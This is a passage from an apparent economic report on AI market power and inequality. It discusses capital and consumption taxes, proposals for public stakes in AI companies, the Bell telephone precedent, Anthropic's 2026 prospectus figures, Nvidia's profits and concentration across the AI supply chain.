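Blocking mergers does not stop a company from growing on its own or from absorbing a competitor without buying it. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and licensed its models, but Inflection remained a separate company.

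Goldstein and Salib discuss two more interventions that other scholars have proposed. One is a public developer, or public money for new private ones. They doubt that either would achieve much, because private investors already spend heavily and the state would have to bid for the same engineers and chips. They would, however, support a public project with a specific goal that companies were unlikely to pursue. The other is cooperative governance, in which a company's profits go to its users instead of distant shareholders. For now the leading developers put all their profits back into research, so either there would be nothing to distribute or research would suffer.

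### Taxing large fortunes

None of these rules stops a fortune from compounding. Trammell and Patel consider a steep, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. If large fortunes grow at 8 per cent a year and others at 5 per cent, a yearly tax at rate t stops the gap from widening when

1.08 × (1 − t) = 1.05,

which gives a rate of about 2.8 per cent. Without the tax, a group that starts with 10 per cent of all wealth owns 65 per cent after a century. With it, the group still owns 10 per cent. If the government gives the proceeds to everyone else as capital, and they don't spend it, a rate of 2.5 per cent is enough at the start, because the payments make the other fortunes grow faster.

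The necessary tax rate depends on how fast the economy grows. If automation raised the two growth rates to 80 and 50 per cent, the tax would have to be about 17 per cent a year. A tax rate that parliament set today could therefore soon be far too low.

Trammell and Patel admit that their tax would slow growth, but they would accept that to limit inequality. Any tax on capital encourages people to spend now instead of saving. Today growth comes mainly from better technology, so less saving makes a country poorer than it would have been but need not slow its growth permanently. Once machines can build more machines without workers, growth comes from saving. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent and people save 80 per cent of their income, so the economy grows at 8 per cent. If a tax lowers saving to 70 per cent, growth falls to 7 per cent, and after fifty years the economy is 37 per cent smaller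 than it would have been.

Albrecht argues that workers would pay much of the tax on capital. Who bears a tax depends on who can avoid it, and savers can avoid this one by saving less. Suppose they insist on earning 10 per cent after tax. If the government takes 20 per cent of capital income, they stop adding capital once its return falls to 12.5 per cent before tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages are lower.

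The production formula from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. The table compares the economy with and without the tax after savers have fully adjusted, assuming a weight of 0.3 on capital, one unit of labour and no depreciation.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital without tax | Capital with tax | Wage without tax | Wage with tax | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
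| 2 | 441 | 36 | 4.90 | 1.75 | 0.90 |

Even if the government gives workers all the tax revenue, they end up slightly worse off when the elasticity is 1 and far worse off when it is 2, where they get 2.65 instead of 4.90. Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel's forecast of inequality requires capital to respond strongly to returns, while their tax works only if it responds weakly. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital to another country, but they could still spend it instead of saving it.

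Under the formula, a tax could also stop growth altogether. With an elasticity of 2, capital always earns at least 9 per cent before tax, so savers who are content with 8 per cent would go on accumulating for ever. With a 20 per cent tax on returns, they would need 10 per cent before tax and would stop at 441 units. A tax below about 11 per cent would let growth continue.

These results assume that savers won't accept less than a fixed return. Albrecht calls this a benchmark and says it could be wrong in either direction. If the rich become more patient as their wealth grows, for example, the tax could hurt workers even more. But people who want more capital however much they have will probably keep saving even at a lower return, so taxing them would reduce investment less. The table also assumes that every saver pays the tax. A tax on large fortunes alone would not change small savers' returns,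 so they could replace some of the missing capital, though probably not all of it if the rich are better at saving and investing.

The objection is strong in the decades when people still earn substantial wages, which are Albrecht's main concern. It weakens as wages become a negligible part of income, the situation Trammell and Patel wrote about. A government could first tax land and monopoly profits, since taxing them does little to discourage useful investment, and turn to ordinary capital as wages lose importance. Taxes on land and other natural resources would not raise enough by themselves, since these resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income and nobody would be willing to own them if the tax took more than they earned.

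### Sharing income without sharing ownership

A flat tax on consumption avoids much of this problem. It takes the same fraction of every dollar people spend, whether they spend it this year or in thirty years, so nobody gains by spending early. If the government returns the money in equal payments, the tax also reduces inequality in what people can buy.

A tax on spending can equalize consumption without spreading ownership. Suppose one family owns all the capital in a fully automated economy and receives the entire national income of 100. It saves 40 and spends 60. The government takes half of all spending as tax and shares the revenue among everyone else. The family pays 30 in tax and gets goods worth 30. Everyone else receives the total revenue of 60, pays half of it back in tax when they spend it, and also gets goods worth 30. The family still owns all the capital, including the new machines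 it buys with its savings of 40.

Ownership drifts in the same direction in a less extreme economy, because the tax doesn't stop the fortunes of the most determined savers from outgrowing the rest. Trammell and Patel conclude that limiting wealth inequality requires a tax that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. A progressive consumption tax would come close, because people eventually spend what they invest. But the rich could postpone their spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

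Ownership matters even to people who care only about their income. In Patel's interview, Imas worried that people who could no longer earn wages and depended on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever was in office. Shares would give them a property right. A government can confiscate shares too, but it usually has to break more laws to do that than to stop the cheques.

Inheritance tax redistributes capital itself, and Trammell and Patel think it discourages saving less than a yearly tax does. People care more about what they can spend themselves than about what their heirs receive, and around half of what they leave is money they would have used if they had lived longer. In the earlier example, a 57 per cent tax on fortunes every thirty years would limit large fortunes as much as a yearly tax of 2.8 per cent. Trammell and Patel would also add to small inheritances, perhaps starting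 with a grant to every newborn. The tax stops working if owners live for centuries or put their money in trusts that never pass it on.

A stranger proposal of theirs is to require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth every year, as American law already requires of foundations. If the government confiscated any shortfall, the rule would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above the limit. It would slow the growth of fortunes without having to be called a tax, but some people would relabel investments, such as research funding, as spending.

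### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that every AI company selling more than $200 million a year pay a one-time tax in shares, which would give a public fund half of the company (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them so that the tax applied only to AI. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund and vote its shares. The fund could never sell the shares or bail out an AI company.

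The payments are uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware, Sanders' office values the fund at $7 trillion. The bill would let the government spend 5 per cent of the shares' average value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American, which matches Sanders' estimate of the first payment. The fund can't sell shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledges that many of them do not yet make a profit.

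Sanders also wants the public to have enough control to block uses of AI that would destroy many jobs. The plan has political appeal for Sanders, who has long campaigned against billionaires. Schena (2026) describes a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half the companies' shares. But the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders says that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, "was not enthusiastic" when they met. OpenAI prefers a smaller stake and has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026) reports that Altman floated the same contribution from every leading AI company. By the Sanders office's valuation, 5 per cent of the same companies would pay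 each American about $100 a year instead of $1,000. OpenAI would give up little, its competitors would contribute too, and the government would gain a financial interest in the success of companies it regulates.

President Trump likes the general idea of the public owning stakes in AI companies. The federal government already holds stakes in Intel and IBM, but in June 2026 it had no legal mechanism for taking them in AI companies, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Stakes would give any administration both influence over the companies and something popular to hand out.

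OpenAI also published broader plans in its April paper, which proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The paper also suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI, and perhaps on automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, calls these ideas "early and exploratory". Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, would tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and exempt people who earn less than $100,000 from federal income tax, Fortune (2026) reports. Khosla would presumably pay more tax under his plan, but it would not change who owns AI companies.

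Anthropic prefers capital accounts, which hold investments in each person's name. The federal government has begun to open them for newborns, and Anthropic would extend them to adults, beginning with young people entering work and workers whose jobs AI threatens most. Part of the funding could be shares in AI companies. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 8 per cent a year holds about $4,000 after eighteen years, so accounts of this size would help very little if many people lost their jobs soon. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly and would have to be combined with direct income support.

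For an economy with unemployment above all historical peaks, Anthropic lists basic income, public wealth funds, higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as options, but is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further, writing that if demand for labour fell permanently, governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Anthropic thus currently supports the measures that would cost it little and postpones a decision on the expensive ones. It has a good reason to wait, since nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, but waiting also suits Anthropic because it would have to pay for such measures.

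### Which shares should the public own?

A fund that held only shares in AI developers could miss most of the gains from AI. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four developers each have revenue of $10 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, so they make a combined profit of $400 billion, about 0.06 per cent of world output. A public fund that owned half of each developer would receive 0.03 per cent. Most of the gains would go to customers, or to another part of the supply chain with less competition.

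Patel raised a similar problem in the interview. The government might give everyone shares in Anthropic, only for Anthropic to fail and an unknown robotics company to take over the economy. Trammell's solution was to raise money with a broad tax, buy shares at the market price and distribute them. If the government bought a little of every company, it would not have to guess which would win. Norway's oil fund already owns small stakes in thousands of companies around the world. Buying shares broadly is probably a better design than taking them from a few famous companies, although it needs tax revenue at the start and gives the government less control over how developers use AI.

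Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, pointed out that shares would be of little use in a crisis six months away. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes automatically, could help immediately. A government would probably need both cash for the first years and shares for the long run.

People could also buy more of the economy if the law let them. Trammell and Patel suggest allowing banks to invest more of their savers' deposits in private companies, and making it easier for companies to list on the stock market or harder for them to stay private. If the banks' investments failed, taxpayers would bear some of the losses through deposit insurance. Trammell and Patel also mention a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few giant companies, or even one, which anyone could invest in and governments would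 regulate like utilities. Wider access would narrow the gap in returns but wouldn't help the quarter of Americans who have no wealth to invest.

### The Bell telephone system

The United States ran a managed market in telephones for most of the twentieth century. After Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they operated nearly half of the country's telephones. Many did not connect to AT&T's Bell network, so some shops needed two telephones to reach all their customers. AT&T bought many of the independents. In 1913, facing an antitrust case, it agreed to connect the remaining ones to its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors without approval. State regulators, joined in 1934 by the Federal Communications Commission, then set its prices.

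Under this arrangement AT&T kept a near-monopoly and a steady return. In exchange it extended the network and charged more for long-distance calls to keep local service cheap. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 35 per cent in 1920 to about 90 per cent in 1970, although rising incomes explain part of this. These profits paid for Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. In 1956 AT&T settled a second antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of unregulated businesses. The company was also unusually widely owned, with about three million shareholders by the early 1980s.

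The regulators also protected AT&T from competitors that posed no danger to the network. A small company sold the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing a call. AT&T banned it, and the FCC upheld the ban in 1955, but a court overturned the decision the following year. The FCC did not allow customers to connect other companies' equipment more generally until 1968. In 1969 it let a newcomer, MCI, build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. Microwave transmission had made it much cheaper to enter the long-distance market, so the case for a single supplier no longer held in that market.

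The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 the company gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent to less than half by the end of the 1990s. The industry then began to consolidate again, and in 2005 one of the seven, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

The managed telephone market lasted about seventy years and brought telephones to nearly everyone, but regulators were slow to notice when competition had become possible. Regulators of AI would have less time, because AI developers replace their best models within months, whereas decades passed between AT&T's deal with the government and the arrival of microwave links.

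### Would the rules protect incumbents?

The Hush-A-Phone case illustrates a general objection to managed markets, that rules tend to help established companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes up 0.5 per cent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $100 million.

Even a tax can favour established companies. One levy on Anthropic's list would charge for each token a model processes. A charge of ten cents per million tokens would raise the price of a cheap open-weight model by 50 per cent, from, say, 20 cents to 30, but would raise the price of a leading closed model priced at $10 by only 1 per cent. The levy would therefore favour developers of expensive models, including Anthropic, whereas a levy on revenue, also on the list, would not.

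Public ownership creates its own conflict of interest. A government that owns half of the leading developers loses money when a newcomer takes their customers, yet it also decides whether to approve the newcomer's data centre or block its merger. Voters who want to protect their dividend might end up supporting the incumbents too.

Whether regulation keeps out new competitors depends largely on the rule. The FCC's 1968 decision opened the market for telephone equipment to anyone. Requirements to connect rivals, let customers take their data elsewhere and sell access on equal terms all make entry easier. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies from the expensive rules, as Sanders' bill does for those with less than $200 million in sales, though a company just under such a limit may decide to stay there. A fund that owns a little of every company gains about as much from a newcomer's success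 as it loses from the incumbent's decline.

A tax on large fortunes is better still in this respect, because the owner pays the same whichever company the money is in. A government could therefore leave prices and products largely to competition, keep entry open with access rules and merger control, and limit concentrated wealth by taxing the owners. It would need to know far less about the technology than telephone regulators did, but it would have to track who owns what.

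## What AI company accounts show about who earns the profits

Public shares in AI developers pay a dividend only if the developers make profits, and a cap on the developers' prices makes sense only if those profits are larger than investors need. A developer with a secure monopoly would earn more than the ordinary return on investment, year after year. A developer facing competition would earn roughly that return, and in a price war it would lose money.

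Anthropic first published detailed accounts in October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares to the public. Amended versions in November added accounts for the third quarter.

### From revenue to an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the $1.16 billion from a year earlier. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives the main costs, and the other line items are calculated by subtraction.

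| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.95 |
| Personnel | −3.15 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.17 |
| Other operating costs | −1.71 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.69** |
| Pay in shares and non-cash donations, added back | +2.31 |
| **Adjusted operating income** | **1.62** |

Compute and infrastructure cost 55 cents per dollar of revenue, down from about two dollars a year earlier.

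The adjusted figure somewhat overstates the company's profitability, because paying staff in shares is a real cost even though it uses no cash. The same people would otherwise want higher salaries, and every new share leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The donations have less to do with the cost of selling AI. A fair estimate of the operating margin is therefore between −4 and +10 per cent of revenue, which is far below a monopoly profit.

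Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion includes $72.4 billion that comes mainly from an increase in the value of its convertible notes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's prospects improve, the shares and the note become more valuable, and the company records the note's increase in value as a loss because it owes more. For example, if an investor lends $1 billion through a note convertible into shares worth $1 billion, and the shares triple in value, the note is worth about $3 billion. The company then records a loss of about $2 billion, although it has paid no cash.

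In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) regards the notes as effectively shares. He adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding in 2021.

Anthropic's cash flow was also positive. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion in the half-year, of which Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment. Part of the cash came from timing, because customers paid before some of Anthropic's own bills fell due. A company can gain from this timing only while it is growing.

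### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic calculates what it calls compute efficiency by dividing its revenue by its spending on compute and infrastructure. This ratio roughly tripled in six months, from less than 70 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute costs were $5.6 billion. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals gives about $1.40 for the first quarter.

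The ratio is the product of three things:

revenue / compute cost = s × n × p,

where s is the share of compute spending that goes on serving customers, n is the number of tokens sold per dollar of that spending, and p is the price per token. If half the compute serves customers, and each dollar of it produces a million tokens that sell for $4, the ratio is 2. It can rise because customers accept higher prices, which might indicate market power, or because better software gets more tokens out of each chip. It also rises when a company moves chips from research to customers, but its next model may then be worse.

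The published figures don't show which of these happened. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the half-year's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and of research compute at $9.7 billion. Those add up to $12.1 billion, more than the $8.95 billion total, so at least one of these figures must measure something else.

An operating loss in the third quarter interrupted Anthropic's improvement. Rijo (2026) quotes the results from the amended prospectus of 2 November in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

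| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The rented compute cost much more than compute under Anthropic's long contracts, so when demand for Claude outgrew the capacity it had reserved, some of the gain went to suppliers with spare chips.

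Customers also gained. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.4 per cent of what revenue would otherwise have been, and slightly more than the operating loss. Lower prices probably also led customers to use more, so keeping prices unchanged would have brought in less than the full $600 million.

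Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed customers more than Anthropic's models did. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth this much, Anthropic lacks a monopolist's secure hold on its customers.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Press reports give very different totals for the compute Anthropic has promised to buy or lease. Reuters counted at least $518 billion over a decade in a confidential draft that named six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. After the October filing, Forlini (2026) reported up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts, and Kahn reached as much as $750 billion by including chip leases.

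The totals differ because reporters counted different contracts and Anthropic kept signing more. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November gives a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Another amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion, with payments running until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

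Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. The share may differ for the larger total. Some contracts are much easier to end. Either side can leave Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth $15 billion a year, at 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm inter.capital.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Sales billed by how much AI customers use made up 80 per cent of first-half revenue, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver. The company has been offering discounts to customers who agree to a minimum spend over several years.

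Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of the commitments in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, slightly more than the roughly $68 billion it would earn in a year at the third quarter's rate. It can afford this, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised about $118 billion more in November by selling shares.

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow to cover its later compute bills. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030, an average of at least $106 billion a year. To earn $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute, it would need about $221 billion a year, more than three times its third-quarter rate. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would earn 64 cents per dollar of compute, slightly less than in late 2025.

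Prices matter just as much. Operating profit in the second quarter was 8.4 per cent of revenue, so an 8.4 per cent price cut would have eliminated it if customers had not increased their usage. A developer with such a thin margin can lose money even while its sales grow quickly.

### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

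Nearly half of OpenAI's costs, roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI paid this one supplier more than it received from all its customers, and investors had to cover the rest of its costs. Microsoft accounted for about 81 per cent of what OpenAI counts as cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers.

A company that wanted to match OpenAI at the frontier would have to pay for much more than training a model and answering users. Goldstein and Salib's estimates of the cost of training GPT-5 and answering ChatGPT's users add up to less than a fifth of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

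OpenAI looks far less profitable than Anthropic, perhaps in large part because its figures are older rather than because of any lasting difference between the companies. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Anthropic spent about $2.85 in the first half of 2025, but only $1.04 in the first half of 2026, after a year of growth.

### Nvidia and the cloud companies

The largest profits so far are further up the supply chain. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter, on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Data centres supplied about 93 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's profit was 56 per cent of its revenue and nearly four times Anthropic's total revenue for the third quarter.

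In the second quarter, for every $2.08 that customers paid Anthropic, the company spent one dollar on compute and kept about 17 cents as operating profit. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre. If 80 cents of that compute dollar went on equipment, and Nvidia supplied all of it at its usual margin, Nvidia would earn roughly 45 cents, compared with Anthropic's 17.

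The true figure is lower, because Anthropic also uses chips that Google and Amazon designed, and part of the dollar pays for electricity and the cloud company's profit. But even half of 45 cents would be more than Anthropic earned. This fits Korinek's suggestion that the profits might go to suppliers of computing power.

Nvidia also gets its money sooner. It records a sale when it delivers the chips, while the cloud company that buys them has to earn back the price over several years. If demand for AI fell next year, Nvidia would keep the profits from past sales, while the cloud companies would be left with idle chips.

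The cloud companies protect themselves with contracts. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The payments begin only as each company delivers the capacity, so the contracts will add to the clouds' revenue gradually.

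An example shows why cloud companies want such contracts. A company that buys equipment for $100 and wants a return of 10 per cent a year has to earn about $26.40 a year for five years after paying for electricity and staff. If the customer leaves after four years and nobody else wants the old chips, the return falls to about 2 per cent. The cloud companies' capital spending, already hundreds of billions of dollars, will therefore earn a good profit only if chips stay useful long enough and customers keep paying.

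Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of its power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. The companies that finance the buildings and power lines can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay them, and they would share its losses if it could not pay.

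Anthropic has begun to take over part of this role. It now plans to buy chips for some data centres that other companies run, instead of renting everything from a cloud provider. This could save it the cloud provider's margin, though it would still pay Nvidia's. It would also have to spend far more of its own capital than the $482 million it spent in early 2026.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

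The companies that sell compute to AI developers also own parts of them. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it also sold about $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies that make chips, design them or run clouds: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker with Nvidia's margin buys $1 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost the chipmaker $440 million, so it records a profit of $560 million. But its cash has fallen by $440 million, and it holds shares recorded at $1 billion. If the shares later became worthless, the chipmaker would have received nothing for its chips.

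Suppliers are not Anthropic's main source of money. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, more than three times as much as the private sale, and most of the buyers were not chip suppliers. Still, $26.0 billion is more than a third of what Anthropic has to pay for compute and other commitments over the next year. Investments also link the companies' reported results. When Anthropic's value rises, the convertible notes increase its own losses, and companies that hold its notes or shares can add a gain to their profits.

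The suppliers' new shares carry no votes, but the suppliers have other ways to influence Anthropic. Franzen reports that cloud companies have at times supplied the company with less capacity than it wanted, and that missing some payments could put it in default on other contracts. Nearly half of its revenue also passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI products. A cloud company can therefore supply a developer, host its sales, own shares in it and compete with it. It profits from the developer's growth in the first three ways, so it has reason not to drive the developer out of business, but not necessarily to let it keep much of the profit.

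### What a $1.5 trillion price implies

Investors evidently expect Anthropic to become very profitable. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

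The yearly profit that would justify a price of V after n years is

E = V × (1 + r)ⁿ / m,

where r is the yearly return that investors want and m is how many times its yearly profit the company is worth by then. With a return of 10 per cent, no dividends and five years to wait, $1.5 trillion has to become $2.42 trillion. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion in November, about 14 times its latest quarterly profit multiplied by four. A company that investors expected to keep growing quickly might be worth 25 times its profit.

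| Value as a multiple of profit | Profit needed after five years | Revenue needed at a 10% margin | At 25% | At 56%, like Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $173 billion | $1,730 billion | $690 billion | $310 billion |
| 25 | $97 billion | $970 billion | $390 billion | $170 billion |

Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. To reach the lowest figure in the table, that revenue would have to grow two and a half times even with Nvidia's margin, and at least fourteen times with a 10 per cent margin. The calculation leaves out any new shares the company issues, which would raise the profit it needs.

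PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in more detail what Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, would need to justify that valuation: revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's was 44 per cent in the second quarter, and calculated that a margin below 35 per cent would reduce Anthropic's fair value by 70 to 81 per cent. If costs and usage stayed the same, a 14 per cent price cut would reduce the margin from 44 to 35 per cent.

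The price also implies that investors expect more than an ordinary return. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before November and then raised about $118 billion more, for a total of about $259 billion. A 10 per cent return on that money would be $26 billion a year, but the profit required in the table is at least $97 billion. The difference looks like rent, though part of it compensates early investors for the risk that the company would fail, and part is a return on research that isn't recorded on balance sheets. The same is true of Kurz's estimates of monopoly profit.

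Share prices are a poor guide to profits this far in the future. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November, a third below their opening price five days earlier, before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). The fall from the opening price to the low cut the company's value by about $650 billion. By 4 December the shares had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

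### Two readings of the accounts

Those who expect one or a few developers to dominate can point out that Anthropic went from spending nearly three dollars for each dollar of revenue to roughly breaking even within a year. Very few newcomers could raise $119.5 billion in one month, as Anthropic and its selling shareholders did in November, or find suppliers willing to sign contracts worth $900.9 billion. If rivals can't obtain similar capacity, those contracts may protect Anthropic better than any secret training method.

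A leading AI company might extend its lead by using AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the company also warned that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve self-improving AI, which suggests it expects them to pursue it too.

Those who expect lasting competition can point to the price cuts, customers' freedom to leave, and the share of revenue that goes to suppliers. On this reading, developers compete away much of what they earn by lowering prices and spending ever more on compute, so most of the benefit goes to customers and chip companies.

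This second reading better fits the accounts for 2025 and 2026. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, while Nvidia kept more than half of its revenue as profit. But a developer that spends heavily to win a future monopoly would also report losses now, so the losses don't prove that competition will last. They also do little to ease concerns about inequality, since profits that move from a developer to a chip company still go to shareholders.

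### Why growth makes margins hard to read

A developer orders most of its compute long before it knows how much it will sell. If it expects revenue of $20 billion and reserves $10 billion of compute, it plans to earn $2 of revenue per dollar of compute. That ratio rises to 3 if customers want $30 billion of AI and the developer can serve them by using its chips more fully, and falls to 1 if they want only $10 billion. In a business that grows fourteenfold in a year, forecasting errors can easily affect this ratio more than market power does.

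That growth can't continue for long. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent in September, so customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. If Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in each of the next two years, it would go from $68 billion a year to $5.5 trillion. Well before then, customers will have given AI most of the work they want it to do, and they'll have more reason to look for savings.

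A growing developer's accounts also combine the income from one model with the cost of training the next, which is why Amodei expects profits once training budgets stop growing so fast. But prices may have fallen by then. Suppose a model brings in 100 over a year and costs 40 to run, while the developer spends 60 on training its successor and breaks even. If the successor cost only 30 to train, the developer's margin would be 30 per cent, but if rivals also forced prices down by 30 per cent, that profit would disappear. Breaking even today therefore doesn't show whether the developer will later be profitable.

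Finally, scarce compute may have kept prices, and therefore margins, high in 2026, as in Cournot's model. Much of the capacity that Anthropic has reserved is not yet in service, and its competitors are adding capacity too. If supply catches up with demand, both developers and chip companies may have to lower their prices. High margins would be much stronger evidence of lasting market power if a developer still earned them when compute was plentiful.

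## Market shares and capability gaps along the AI supply chain

Market shares and test scores are evidence about competition that does not depend on how developers account for their compute. In August 2026, Akimitsu compared most layers of the supply chain by their Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. Only the first two layers in the table fall below 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

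| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest developer) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three largest companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three largest companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

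High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, packaging joins the two, and lithography machines print the circuits. For AI chips as a whole, Akimitsu gives only the leading company's share, 86 per cent, which is evidently Nvidia's. That share alone puts the index at 7,396 at least.

Akimitsu squares the share of each company that a source names and leaves out the small ones that the source lumps together, so every figure is a minimum. The omission hardly matters for packaging, where a single rival with the other 10 per cent would raise the index only from 8,100 to 8,200. It matters more in a fragmented market. If four named companies held 15 per cent each, the index would be 900, but it would rise to 2,500 if one other company held the remaining 40 per cent.

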